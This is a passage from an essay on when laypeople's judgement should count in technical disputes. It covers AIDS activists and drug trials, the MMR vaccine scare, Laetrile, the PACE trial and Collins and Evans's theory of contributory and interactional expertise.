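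Activists also took sides in existing disputes among experts. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a specialist in clinical trials at Yale, described two attitudes to trials. "Fastidious" researchers want very similar patients and few complications, so that the results are clean. "Pragmatic" researchers want patients as doctors actually see them, including those who have other illnesses and take other drugs. John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, explained the distinction to his readers in 1988.

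Terry Sutton's case shows why activists cared about the entry rules for trials. He was going blind from a viral infection and wanted to join a trial of a drug that might save his sight. The researchers excluded him because he had already tried another drug for the infection, a rule meant to keep the data clean. His roommate, who faced the same choice, was putting off treatment so that he would still qualify when a good trial opened.

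Some government statisticians agreed with the activists. Susan Ellenberg, who advised on the design of the federal AIDS trials, picked up ACT UP's research agenda at a conference in Montreal in 1989. Most of her notes in the margins complained that the authors had misunderstood something, but in many places she was surprised that researchers were not already doing what it proposed. She took the agenda back to her colleagues and later invited activists to their meetings. David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, argued that researchers could let participants take other medicines. Random assignment should put similar proportions of people taking other medicines in both groups, so those medicines will not bias the comparison.

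Rebecca Smith of ACT UP later said that statisticians had been proposing many of the activists' ideas about trial design for years. Epstein points out that cancer researchers had already adopted many of them. The activists therefore strengthened one group of experts against another rather than overruling the experts as a whole. It is hard to say how much would have changed without them, or how soon.

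Like the Cumbrian farmers, the activists also contributed knowledge from their own experience. They could predict which trials patients would join and which rules patients would ignore. Eigo told a meeting of trial specialists that researchers at a New York site had screened 150 people with AIDS for a trial of the drug ddI and found three who met the entry criteria. Fauci came to think that activists probably had a better feel than the researchers for what would work in practice.

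### What changed

Researchers broadened the entry criteria for trials, recruited more varied patients and let more of them take other medicines while enrolled. Outside the trials, the FDA announced in July 1988 that people could import small amounts of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use, and the parallel track followed. Activists became full voting members of the federal committees that oversaw AIDS drug trials. They also sat on hospital ethics boards and company advisory boards, and represented patients when the FDA's advisers considered new drugs.

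Activists and local doctors once produced the evidence for a treatment themselves. Inhaled pentamidine looked likely to prevent pneumocystis pneumonia, and in February 1987 researchers in Fauci's programme rated a trial of it a high priority. Three months later the activist Michael Callen asked Fauci to recommend it to doctors immediately. Fauci refused because there were no data, and Callen told his colleagues that they would have to test it themselves. The government's trials did not start recruiting until June 1988. Meanwhile, a group of patients and doctors in New York and a network of doctors in San Francisco ran their own trials, the San Francisco one without a placebo. In 1989 the FDA approved the treatment based on their data, the first time it had approved a drug based solely on research by community doctors.

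It was reasonable for Fauci to refuse to call an untested treatment effective, and for Callen not to ask him to take the patients' word for it after that. FDA inspectors reviewed the New York group's methods and paperwork and were satisfied. The trial succeeded by meeting the ordinary standard of proof, and doctors did much of the work. It is therefore better evidence that patients can choose a good question and help organise a trial to answer it than that they can judge a drug without one.

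The activists' influence had limits. Epstein compares them to hospital clergy, who may advise but do not run the ward. When activists turned to basic research on the virus, he was less sure that being a patient gave them any special insight. Jon Turney, reviewing the book in Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials* (1997), likewise wrote that activists had changed how researchers tested drugs, but that it was unclear how far they had affected the search for new ones. Eric Feldman, in Issues in Science and Technology's *AIDS and Objectivity*, objected that Epstein generalised about an "AIDS movement" from gay activists in a few organisations and a small set of influential scientists. That objection is fair, but Epstein's account is better supported than Wynne's in one respect, because it includes the views of the scientists whom the activists attacked, in their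 own words.

### ddC and the surrogate markers

The activists had a weaker case when they moved from how to run trials to what should count as proof that a drug worked. Deaths take a long time to accumulate, especially among healthier patients. In Volberding's trial of AZT in infected people without symptoms, only 33 of the 428 participants on placebo had developed AIDS after an average of 55 weeks. Researchers wanted an earlier sign of whether a drug worked.

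A surrogate marker is a measurement that researchers use in place of endpoints that directly measure how a patient "feels, functions or survives", in the words of an FDA physician quoted by BioWorld. In AIDS the main marker was the number of helper T cells, or CD4 cells, in a cubic millimetre of blood. The count falls as the disease advances, so a drug that raised it ought to help.

Activists had strong reasons to want trials to measure something other than deaths. ACT UP's 1989 agenda called for an end to placebo trials that relied on "body counts" to prove that a drug worked. Activists were also pressing for approval of ddI and ddC, two relatives of AZT, because some patients could not tolerate AZT and others had stopped benefiting from it. Many experts shared their impatience. Deborah Cotton, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told a meeting covered by BioWorld that it was difficult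 to justify waiting ten years for a trial result.

Regulators made large concessions to the activists. The FDA approved ddI in 1991 after a small rise in CD4 cells among people taking it, while the count kept falling in people taking AZT. Treatment Action Group's *TAG at 20 Part II* notes that the approval came before the final results could show whether the rise predicted any real benefit. In 1992 the FDA issued formal rules for accelerated approval based on such evidence, and approved ddC that year for use with AZT.

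A marker can track a disease accurately and still mislead about a treatment. Aspirin lowers the fever of someone with pneumonia but does not treat the pneumonia. According to Pink Sheet's *Surrogate Endpoints for AIDS Drugs*, Thomas Fleming, a statistician at the University of Washington, told a meeting of the Institute of Medicine that an AIDS drug could raise the T-cell count and also act on the body in some other way that left patients worse off overall. He wanted long-term studies to find out whether the marker and the outcome moved together. Volberding and his co-authors raised a simpler worry about their own trial. HIV mutates, so a drug might delay the disease for a while and then lose its effect, without extending patients' lives.

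Experts disagreed about the evidence even then. After Volberding's trial, American officials recommended AZT for infected people whose CD4 count was below 500, with or without symptoms. Project Inform went further and suggested that the only question left was whether everyone with HIV should start at once. Researchers in Britain, Ireland and France decided that the same results settled little about the long term, and carried on with a similar trial called Concorde. Its results, published in 1993, showed that people who started AZT early had higher CD4 counts than people who waited until their disease had advanced, but did not live longer.

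The evidence on ddC was mixed. In one large American trial, researchers found no overall benefit from adding it to AZT in patients who had already been taking AZT for some time. In another, ACTG 175, the combination slowed the disease in people who had never taken AZT. So ddC helped some patients, but a patient or doctor reading the label in 1992 could not have known which ones.

In 1988 Harrington, who wrote the glossary, helped write a handbook that accused the FDA of blocking promising drugs. He later changed his mind. In *Access Versus Answers*, Harrington (1996) wrote that the reforms activists had worked out with the government and the companies now seemed to be "actually impeding the gathering of useful information". He argued that researchers had planned their trials as if the early drugs were strong, when in fact they were weak, so many trials were too small to show anything.

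The arithmetic supports him. Suppose that 20 in every 100 patients on the old drug get worse within a year, and a new drug cuts this to 5. A trial with 100 patients in each group should show a gap of about 15, which luck alone would seldom produce. If the new drug only cuts the figure to 15, the expected gap is 5, and luck alone will often produce a gap that large. The trial would need about 1,000 patients in each group to show the difference reasonably clearly. Treatment Action Group's *Controversial Nucleoside Study Awakens To A World Strangely Disaffected* recounts that Cotton gave up leading ACTG 175 for a similar reason. She thought the trial could distinguish the other treatments from AZT only if they were dramatically better or worse.

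By then Harrington had left ACT UP for the Treatment Action Group, a smaller organisation that grew out of ACT UP's New York committee. In August 1995 the Treatment Action Group's *FDA Regulation of Anti-HIV Drugs* described the incentive the new rules had created. If small studies of markers give a company favourable results and large studies of illness and death give it unfavourable ones, the company will prefer not to run the large ones. In the case of ddC, regulators had stopped asking whether the drug was safe and effective and instead asked whether to study it further or just approve it. The group observed that conservative policy analysts and some AIDS activists had been proposing this approach since 1988.

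The activists' mistake was partly one of timing. The same group's article on ACTG 175 lists the largest fall in the amount of virus in the blood under each treatment. The falls are measured in logs, so a one-log fall leaves a tenth of the virus and a two-log fall leaves a hundredth.

| Treatment | Largest fall (logs) | Virus remaining |
|---|---|---|
| ddC | 0.3 to 0.5 | 32% to 50% |
| AZT | 0.5 to 0.7 | 20% to 32% |
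| AZT with ddC | 0.8 to 1 | 10% to 16% |
| MK-639, a newer kind of drug | 1.5 to 2 | 1% to 3% |

Newer drugs, combined with older ones, turned out to keep people alive, and the amount of virus in the blood later became the standard marker in HIV trials. Activists and regulators had been sensible to look for a faster measure than counting deaths, but they trusted one too early, when the drugs were so weak that a modest change in the CD4 count was a poor guide to survival.

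The ddC dispute also shows what happens when people treat access to a drug and approval of it as the same request. A dying patient who asks to take an unproven drug is choosing a risk, and the parallel track allowed that without anyone having to pretend that the drug worked. Approval is a finding of fact on which every other patient and doctor relies. When activists sought approval as a way to get access, patients' right to choose began to replace evidence that the drug worked.

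### Lay experts and everyone else

As activists learned more, many of them came to share the researchers' view of evidence. ACT UP's 1988 handbook had called it unethical to give a placebo to any group of seriously ill people. A few years later, Epstein found, nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos in trials for a condition with no proven treatment. Several leading figures, mostly on the East Coast, now wanted strict trials and hard data. Other activists accused them of conservatism, and of being so dazzled by science that they had lost touch with the people they spoke for.

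The activists' views changed as they learned more about trials. People who take a drug every day badly want to know whether it works, and the activists came to understand why a loose trial might never show this. Epstein doesn't think officials had bought anyone off. But nobody who had spent years on federal committees could still claim to see trials as an ordinary patient did. Harrington, recalling his first testimony to a government panel, said the activists lost some of their innocence once they were partly responsible for what happened.

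The new knowledge did not spread evenly. Project Inform taught its readers how to evaluate medical studies, and the newsletters reached thousands, but only a few people could spend their days learning virology and flying to Washington. Epstein cites Gilbert Elbaz, who studied ACT UP in New York and described a divide between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. Some members resented the access to officials that white men in particular had. These quarrels, and fear that officials were taming the movement, contributed to formal splits in several cities. Activists seemed torn over whether wider participation would lead to better drugs or whether patients would be better off leaving the science to experts, who now included a few activists.

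## Cases where lay judgement failed or remains disputed

Scholars wrote about the Cumbrian farmers and the AIDS activists because these laypeople had a point, so the cases are not a random sample of disputes between laypeople and experts. Suppose laypeople are right in 10 of every 100 such disputes, and scholars write up half of those but only one in thirty of the others. They will publish five successes and three failures, and their readers will conclude that laypeople are usually right.

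Collins and Evans complained in 2002 that studies of experts and the public all recommended more participation by laypeople, which made it easy to suspect a political motive. They listed counterexamples, including AD-X2, a battery additive launched in the 1940s. Scientific advisers found that it had no significant effect, but its users lobbied so hard that the director of the US National Bureau of Standards temporarily lost his job. Collins and Evans chose their examples to make a point, as their critics do when they cite the residents of Flint, Michigan, who complained about their contaminated water. Neither set of examples shows how often laypeople are right, but the failures can show how lay judgement goes wrong.

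### The MMR vaccine and autism

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, who researched bowel disease at the Royal Free Hospital in London, published a paper in *The Lancet* with twelve colleagues. It described twelve children with bowel problems who had lost skills such as speech, most of whom had a diagnosis of autism. The parents of eight of the children linked the first signs to the MMR vaccine, a single injection against measles, mumps and rubella that British children first receive soon after their first birthday. In the paper, the team said they had not proved a link, but Wakefield told a press conference that he would prefer parents to use separate vaccines.

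Parents had some reason to distrust official reassurance. In 1992 the British government stopped using two brands of MMR because their mumps component occasionally caused meningitis. In 1996 ministers admitted that BSE, a fatal cattle disease, had probably spread to people, after years of telling the public that beef was safe.

Chance alone would also often produce what the parents observed. Suppose 600,000 children a year have the vaccine, one in 100 is autistic, and the parents of those 6,000 first notice the signs at some point in the following twelve months. If the dates are spread evenly over the year, about 230 families will notice the first signs within a fortnight of the injection, even if the vaccine does nothing. Each family will remember the order of events correctly, but finding out whether the vaccine plays any part requires comparing vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones,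 or one period with another.

Epidemiologists, who study disease in whole populations, made both comparisons. In 1999 Brent Taylor and colleagues examined 498 cases of autism in north London. Diagnoses had risen steadily with each year of birth, with no jump when MMR arrived in 1988, and parents had not noticed a loss of skills more often in the months after vaccination than at other times. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues reported that, among 537,303 children born in Denmark, those who had been vaccinated were no more likely to be autistic than the roughly 18% who had not. Hideo Honda and colleagues found in 2005 that autism diagnoses in Yokohama kept rising among children born after the city had stopped using MMR.

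In the largest single study, published in 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children, 6,517 of whom were diagnosed with autism. The rate among children who had received the MMR vaccine was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). Even the top of that range would mean only a 2% increase on a risk of about 1%, or two extra cases per 10,000 children.

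Scholars who defended the parents mostly avoided saying that the vaccine caused autism. Collins and colleagues report that Wynne and the philosopher of science Jerry Ravetz told a workshop in 2008 that worried parents were asking "relevant questions" and that others were unreasonably dismissing them. The source for these remarks is notes taken by Evans, an opponent, but published work took a similar line. Mike Poltorak and colleagues interviewed mothers in Brighton and found that many wanted to know whether their own child, with a particular medical history, was at special risk. An average over half a million children could in principle hide a small vulnerable group.

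Collins and colleagues reply that seeing signs of autism soon after the injection is emotionally overwhelming but "statistically meaningless". They are right that one child's history cannot show a population effect, because nobody can know how that child would have developed without the vaccine. But their wording is too strong if it means that such reports are worthless, since a cluster of them can be a good reason to start a study. They also say that epidemiologists could detect no increase in autism in countries that adopted MMR. In Britain, recorded autism was increasing both before and after the vaccine was introduced, so the important finding was that the trend did not change.

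The mothers' question about vulnerable children was fair, and researchers investigated it. Hviid's team looked separately at children with an autistic sibling and at children with other known risk factors, and found no added risk in either group. Parents deciding in 1999 did not have this finding, though they did have Taylor's. The defence therefore supports the parents' right to have the question investigated, but not a right to decide the answer.

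The scare over the MMR vaccine began with Andrew Wakefield, a qualified doctor writing in a leading journal, *The Lancet*. Most parents who refused the vaccine were trusting one expert over many others. The journalist Brian Deer later revealed that lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers had been paying Wakefield, and that the medical records of the children in the study did not match the paper. Some of the children had shown signs of developmental problems before the injection. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, and the General Medical Council struck Wakefield off the medical register.

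By then many parents had declined the MMR vaccine because of it. In England, the share of children who had received MMR by their second birthday fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. According to KFF's *Measles Elimination Status* (2025), each measles case causes an average of 12 to 18 further infections where nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out only if each case infects fewer than one other person on average, which requires between 92% and 94% of people to be immune. If only 80% are, a case that would have infected 15 people infects three. England and Wales confirmed 56 cases of measles in 1998 and 1,370 in 2008.

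Vaccination later recovered in England, but measles has returned on a larger scale elsewhere. The US disease agency, CDC (2026), counted 285 American cases in 2024 and 2,289 in 2025. *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reported 6,039 cases and nine deaths in 2026 by 24 November. The United States had lost its official status as free of continuous measles transmission a week earlier. Across the Americas, the regional health agency, PAHO (2026), confirmed 14,891 cases and 29 deaths in 2025. The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) gives the agency's 2026 count as 58,213 cases by 13 November.

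England had 959 confirmed measles cases in 2025 (UKHSA, *Confirmed cases of measles in England*, 2026) and 970 in 2026 by 17 August (Chemist and Druggist, *Measles cases in 2026 have already exceeded 2025*, 2026). Two people in England had died of measles by June 2026, and most of the year's cases were in unvaccinated children aged ten or under (UKHSA, *Latest measles figures published as two deaths confirmed in 2026*, 2026).

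Collins and colleagues call the surge in measles the predictable outcome of the revolt against MMR, which is partly right. In the United States, vaccination among children starting school fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26. KFF lists growing doubt about the vaccine among the causes of the outbreaks, along with cuts to public health budgets and mixed messages from federal officials. CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* (2026) notes that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has spread doubts about measles vaccines for years without scientific evidence. Kennedy is a lawyer with no medical training, so Americans who defer to their health secretary are now deferring to a layperson.

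### An apricot-stone remedy, an oil store and a staged crash

Laetrile, a drug derived from a substance in apricot stones, can release cyanide in the body. Promoters sold it in the United States as a cancer remedy, and in the 1970s a campaign for "freedom of choice" persuaded more than twenty states to legalise it, although the FDA had never approved it. In 1978 the National Cancer Institute asked doctors across the country for cases in which Laetrile had helped. Tens of thousands of Americans had taken it by then, but the institute received only 93 cases, of which 67 had enough detail to judge. A panel found that tumours had shrunk in six.

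Six successes could not show whether Laetrile worked, because nobody knew how many patients had taken it and died. Charles Moertel and colleagues therefore gave it to 178 cancer patients and published the results in 1982. One patient's tumour shrank enough to count as a response, but the response did not last. In most patients the cancer was growing again within months, and several had dangerous amounts of cyanide in their blood. Collins and Evans conclude that the citizens who campaigned for Laetrile seem to have been fooled. The campaigners had often met people who felt better after taking it, but they were less likely to meet patients whose treatment had failed, because those patients were more likely to have died.

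In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused floating oil store, in the deep Atlantic, with the British government's approval. Greenpeace activists occupied it, and German motorists boycotted Shell's petrol stations. In June, Greenpeace announced that its own samples indicated about 5,500 tonnes of oil on board, roughly a hundred times Shell's estimate. Shell gave up the plan a few days later. In September, Greenpeace apologised because its activists had taken the samples from a pipe leading to the storage tanks rather than from the tanks. Independent surveyors later put the amount at roughly 100 tonnes or less.

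Collins and Evans mention the Brent Spar protests in one sentence, as an example of the public being wrong. Greenpeace's estimate of the oil on board was badly wrong, but the boycott had begun weeks before Greenpeace announced that figure, and many protesters objected to any company using the sea as a dump. A correct measurement of the oil would not have refuted that objection, because it was about how people should treat the sea. In 1998 the governments around the north-east Atlantic banned the dumping of almost all steel offshore installations.

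The Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations of England and Wales, invited television viewers to judge the flasks in which it moved spent nuclear fuel by rail, though the viewers had no samples to examine. On 17 July 1984 it crashed a train into one of the flasks at high speed, and the flask survived. "If they're not convinced by this they won't be convinced by anything," said the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall.

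Collins and Evans describe two details that an untrained viewer would have missed. Engineers had removed the flask wagon's wheels, which might have dug into the ground and made the blow harder. There were no rails beyond the point of impact, where a rail might have pierced the flask. In December that year, American agencies crashed an airliner to test a fuel additive meant to reduce fires, and newspapers declared the additive a failure after a spectacular blaze. Experts pointed out that the crash was more severe than planned, that a steel pylon had entered one of the engines, and that some passengers could have escaped.

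Collins and Evans conclude that fewer members of the public should have taken part in judging these tests. That is an odd description of television viewers, who had no say in the design of either crash. Viewers lacked the expertise to spot the missing rails, but they still seem to have found Marshall unconvincing. They needed a report from independent engineers before he announced what the crash had proved. Collins and Evans come close to saying this when they add that the judges should have included experts from environmental and safety groups.

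### The PACE trial

Patients have also corrected researchers on a question of statistics. Chronic fatigue syndrome, also called ME or ME/CFS, is a long illness of unknown cause that leaves people exhausted and often makes them worse after even slight exertion. In 2011 the psychiatrist Peter White and colleagues published the PACE trial, the largest trial of treatments for the illness, in *The Lancet*. They had randomly assigned 641 British patients to four groups. All received specialist medical care, and three of the groups also received a therapy:

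- cognitive behavioural therapy, which aimed to change how patients thought about their illness and about activity;
- graded exercise therapy, which increased their activity step by step;
- pacing, in which they learned to stay within the limits of their energy.

The patients rated their own fatigue and physical function. White and colleagues reported that about 60% of those given behavioural or exercise therapy had improved, compared with 45% of those given medical care alone. In 2013 they reported that 22% of patients given either therapy had recovered, compared with 7% of those given medical care alone.

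Patients who read the papers noticed that the researchers had changed their definitions since publishing the trial's protocol, the advance plan for analysing the results. Physical function was scored from 0 to 100 using questions about activities such as climbing stairs and carrying shopping. Patients needed a score of 65 or less to enter the trial. The protocol required at least 85 for recovery, but the 2013 paper required only 60. A patient could therefore enter with a score of 65, fall to 60, and still meet that part of the definition of recovery.

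In 2014 Alem Matthees, an Australian patient, used Britain's freedom of information law to ask Queen Mary University of London for the anonymised data. The university refused, arguing partly that someone might identify the participants. The Information Commissioner ordered the university to release the data. It appealed and lost in August 2016, after spending more than £200,000 on the case. Matthees and another patient, Tom Kindlon, then worked with the psychologist Carolyn Wilshire and others to calculate recovery by the protocol's definition. The trial team had just published the improvement figures by the protocol's rules. The table gives the percentage of each group that improved or recovered.

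| Measure | Behavioural therapy | Graded exercise | Pacing | Medical care alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, as published in 2011 | 59 | 61 | 42 | 45 |
| Improved, by the protocol | 20 | 21 | 9 | 10 |
| Recovered, as published in 2013 | 22 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| Recovered, by the protocol | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The patients' reanalysis is more damaging to the trial's result for recovery than to its result for improvement. By the protocol's definition, so few people recovered in any group that chance could explain the differences between the groups. But about twice as many patients improved with either therapy as with medical care alone.

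In a 2019 reply, Michael Sharpe, Kimberley Goldsmith and Trudie Chalder argued that they had changed the analysis before seeing the results, with the approval of the trial's oversight committees. They also argued that the original scoring was less sensitive to change and that researchers have no agreed definition of recovery. These are reasonable answers to the charge that the researchers picked definitions to suit the results, but they do not explain why a person could count as recovered with a score low enough to enter the trial.

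Another weakness would have remained whatever threshold was chosen. Patients knew which therapy they were getting, and the main results were their own ratings of how they felt. Researchers in the AIDS drug trials had used dummy pills to deal with this problem, but there is no equivalent for exercise.

In 2007 NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommended behavioural and exercise therapy for people with mild or moderate illness. Its 2021 guideline tells doctors not to offer graded exercise therapy, and to offer behavioural therapy only to help people manage their symptoms, not as a cure. NICE's reviewers rated the evidence that the therapies worked as low or very low in quality, and they also considered patients' reports that exercise had harmed them. They assessed many trials, so it is hard to say how much the reanalysis contributed to the change. The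 argument continues, and in 2023 White and a large group of other specialists published a paper accusing NICE of mishandling the evidence.

### What experience could reveal

The Greenpeace activists who were wrong about Brent Spar had never worked with its storage tanks, and the viewers who were wrong about the fuel flask had seen only a few seconds of film. But a lack of direct experience does not explain the other failures. Parents know their children better than any epidemiologist does, Laetrile patients knew how they felt, and the people who wrote in praise of AD-X2 had used it in their own batteries.

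The lay people in these cases could not learn the disputed fact from experience, because they saw only what happened after the vaccine, the drug or the additive, not what would have happened without it. A farmer who sees the grass disappear after putting too many sheep on a small valley field can compare it with the same field when it held fewer sheep. Parents cannot make that comparison with the MMR vaccine, because a child has a first injection only once, at about the age when parents begin to notice autism anyway.

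Patients with ME/CFS are somewhere in between. A woman who is bedridden the day after each of several walks to the shops, but not after days of rest, has made a rough series of comparisons on her own body. Her report that exertion harms her deserves much more weight than a parent's report about one injection. Her doctor still cannot learn from it what share of patients would react as she does, or whether some would benefit from exercise.

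Small or delayed effects can be found only by collecting records of many people and comparing them fairly, so even qualified doctors cannot detect them from their own patients. If MMR did cause two extra cases of autism in every 10,000 children, a family doctor could vaccinate children for a whole career without being able to notice. The doctors who trusted the harmful early antiviral drugs had the same problem.

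Living with the illness helped the PACE patients see what to check, because they knew that someone who scores 60 for physical function is not well. But they worked out the recovery figures from the protocol and the trial's data, with help from academics who could do the statistics. Nobody outside the trial team, whatever their qualifications, could have done this before September 2016, because the university was still refusing to release the data.

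## Collins and Evans's theory of expertise

A minister who hears from farmers, patients or parents usually has to decide whether to listen long before anyone knows who was right. Collins and Evans, who worked together at Cardiff University, wanted a way to tell in advance which people without formal qualifications belong in a technical discussion. Scholars have cited their 2002 paper more than 1,400 times, according to Scopus.

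### The argument of 2002

Collins had spent nearly thirty years helping to show that science is more ordinary than it looks. When one laboratory fails to repeat another's result, the result may be wrong or the second laboratory may have done the work badly. Scientists must decide whether the work was good before they can use the failure as evidence, and they can argue about that indefinitely. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015). Scientists end the argument by relying on trust and reputation as well as data.

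Collins and Evans place their work in a history of three "waves". Scholars of the First Wave, in the 1950s and 1960s, took the success of science for granted and tried to explain it. Scholars of the Second Wave, from the early 1970s, watched scientists at work and found that method and experiment alone do not end disputes. The Third Wave is Collins and Evans's own programme. They think the Second Wave refuted the First, but they do not want to refute the Second, which both of them went on practising. Instead, they take up a question it left open: if scientists have no special access to the truth, why should anyone value their advice more than other people's?

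Collins and Evans call the public distrust that arises when certified experts alone make technical decisions the problem of legitimacy. The Second Wave had given scholars a good answer to it, which was to let more people take part, since case studies kept finding uncertified people who knew something useful. But nobody had worked out how far participation in technical judgement should reach beyond certified experts, which is the problem of extension. Collins and Evans concede that in 2002 the more common trouble was still experts making decisions in secret, but they thought the lack of a limit might become a practical problem in the future.

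Collins and Evans argue that governments have to choose advisers before anyone knows which ones are right, because political decisions are needed before scientists agree. Second Wave sociologists could identify the experts in a dispute only after it was settled, which is too late to help a minister decide. In a 2019 summary, Collins and Evans therefore aim for the "best" decision rather than the "right" one. It can take half a century to find out which decision was right, but people can identify the best experts now. In June 1986, a ministry that had consulted peat ecologists and hill farmers might still have misjudged how long the caesium would last, but it would have made a better decision.

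Certificates are a poor guide to who these experts are. Collins and Evans start with disputes such as whether an instrument has detected gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Such a question can be settled by the core set, the scientists whose own experiments or theories bear directly on it. They may number only a dozen. They hold the same degrees as thousands of other physicists but differ in having worked on this problem for years in contact with one another. If experience rather than a diploma makes someone an expert in physics, it is hard to see why experience should count for nothing in hill farming.

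By the same reasoning, Collins and Evans put most scientists with the general public on questions outside their own specialism. A chemistry professor, for example, belongs with the public on vaccines. Scientists learn about other fields from journals, colleagues and the press, all of which simplify, so they are often more certain about a dispute than the people engaged in it. Collins and Evans therefore replace the division between scientists and everyone else with one between specialists in the matter, with or without formal qualifications, and everyone else.

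Collins and Evans want a criterion other than certificates for deciding who counts as an expert. A referee of their 2002 paper objected that scholars who find the boundaries of expertise negotiable are not claiming that everybody should have a say. Collins and Evans replied that without a criterion there is no way to exclude anyone, and that many readers had already concluded that everybody should have a say. The referee was right about the logic, since a blurred boundary can still have clear cases on either side. Collins and Evans rely on this when they begin with clear cases and leave the borderline ones for later. Their reply is better read as a warning about what readers were inferring.

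Collins and Evans get around this problem by treating expertise as something real that people acquire, rather than a label that others give them. They appeal to the experience of their fellow sociologists, who have to learn some of any science they study and can fail to do so. Collins failed completely to learn the theory of amorphous semiconductors, which would have been impossible if expertise were only a label.

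### Contributory, interactional and referred expertise

Contributory expertise is enough skill in a field to add to it. Collins and Evans credit the Cumbrian farmers with it, and say that in some respects it exceeded that of the ministry's scientists. They are right about sheep, grass and gathering a flock, but they go too far in also crediting the farmers with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive land. The farmers had grazed sheep near Sellafield for decades, but they learned little about caesium because they could not see or measure it.

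Real skill can also be out of date or belong to a different problem. Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, two distinguished American scientists, rejected the evidence that HIV causes AIDS. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, blame them for contributing to the decision of Thabo Mbeki, then South Africa's president, not to give antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women. They would have excluded both men because their contributory expertise was outdated. (They call the two Nobel laureates, but only Mullis won the prize.)

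Someone with interactional expertise has enough command of a field's language to discuss the field well with its practitioners, but cannot practise it. Collins's best example is himself. From the mid-1990s he went to almost every conference that gravitational-wave physicists held, and learned to talk physics with them over coffee and dinner, though he could not do their calculations or help build a detector. Peer reviewers and project managers likewise often judge work they could not do themselves.

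A reader of a clear popular book may wrongly feel fluent in its subject. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves using instruments with four-kilometre arms. Collins borrowed his case from a disaffected member of the project, and said the team had not learned enough about stray noise from its 40-metre prototype to build the large detectors with confidence. Barish answered that the prototype was already quiet enough, because arms a hundred times longer would supply the rest of the sensitivity.

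In his write-up, Collins stopped there and challenged readers to work out what he should say next. Someone who has followed the argument so far will probably be stuck. Collins then asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which puts more laser light into the instrument. It had not, and the large detectors would need it. Barish agreed that the new arrangement could bring new noise, but dismissed it as "technical noise", which was boring and hard work to remove but did not threaten the design.

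Knowing what to say next takes tacit knowledge, which people learn from others in the field and cannot get from a book. It includes knowing whom to ignore. Joseph Weber, whose disputed claim to have detected gravitational waves drew Collins to the subject in 1972, published a paper in 1996 linking his old results to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looked like the work of a future Nobel laureate. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls asking physicists about the paper and finding that he was the only one who had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low that they disregarded it.

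Referred expertise is skill in one field that helps a person judge or manage work in another. LIGO's managers came from high-energy physics. Collins and Evans argue that because these managers had once made contributions there, they knew what contributing involves and could run the project better than a sociologist who merely talked well about it. Some of LIGO's scientists thought that high-energy physics was too distant from their work and had given the managers a misleading picture of the skills the detectors required. Collins and Evans admit that the case of General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, seems to contradict their argument. They are most critical of eminent scientists who make claims about distant subjects, because these scientists usually get their ideas of such subjects from simplified accounts.

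### Translation and discrimination

Translation is the ability to put one group's knowledge into terms that another group can use. It requires interactional expertise in both fields and a further skill, which Collins and Evans compare to a journalist's, teacher's or playwright's and admit is hard to explain. A campaigner who speaks for farmers but cannot follow the soil chemistry lacks interactional expertise in the science. An ecologist who also keeps sheep may have interactional expertise in both fields and still be unable to help scientists and farmers understand each other.

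The ministry and the farmers needed someone who could speak the language of both sides. Collins and Evans think that only one side has to learn the other's language for the two to combine what they know, and that the side that learns it must take responsibility for doing so. In Cumbria, they think, the scientists should have learned from the farmers. If that does not happen, they say, people who lack interactional expertise should have a representative who has it, to make sure that the other side uses their knowledge with integrity. For the farmers they suggest a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself, whom the farmers would brief on what the officials were getting wrong.

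The AIDS activists learned the scientists' language for themselves, and Collins and Evans attribute much of the activists' success to this, though they acknowledge that Epstein considers it less important.

Discrimination is the ability to judge between experts without sharing their expertise. People do this by asking whether a claim is consistent, who gains from it, and whether its author has been unreliable before. Collins and Evans think that most people acquire a general form of this ability just by living in a society. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, but other laboratories failed to confirm it. Newspaper readers soon knew that scientists had tested cold fusion and rejected it. Fleischmann knew far more about the subject than they did, but he went on believing in cold fusion. The readers were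 better judges than he was of the narrow question of whether the scientific community had made up its mind.

General social knowledge can easily mislead people who are judging experts. British parents who followed the MMR story in the newspapers had the same social knowledge as the readers who gave up on cold fusion, and many misjudged where medical opinion stood. Collins told Physics Today that people without local knowledge are unreliable judges of experts, and he complained that journalists now present two sides of every scientific story even when the scientists agree.

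Local discrimination comes from long dealings with particular people or institutions, as when the farmers doubted Sellafield's statements more than an outsider would have. It is easy to credit people with this ability too quickly. Wynne described apprentices in the radioactive materials industry who saw no need to learn about radiation because they relied on their understanding of the people and institutions around them. Collins and Evans argue that if these apprentices had bank accounts, they presumably paid in their cheques without studying economics, out of the ordinary trust that holds any society together. Unless the apprentices had some special knowledge of their employer, their confidence was no evidence that the work was safe.

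### Why astrologers stay outside

Collins and Evans argue that experience alone cannot make someone an expert. Most people have long experience of lying in bed in the morning, but anyone could do it equally well without practice. Astrologers are harder to exclude, because drawing up a chart is a skill that an untrained person could not fake in front of other astrologers. Collins and Evans still want to keep astrologers out of technical decisions, so they separate the judgement of which fields are relevant from the later judgement of who is an expert within them. Their theory covers expertise within a field, but they admit that they have "almost nothing to say" about the choice of fields.

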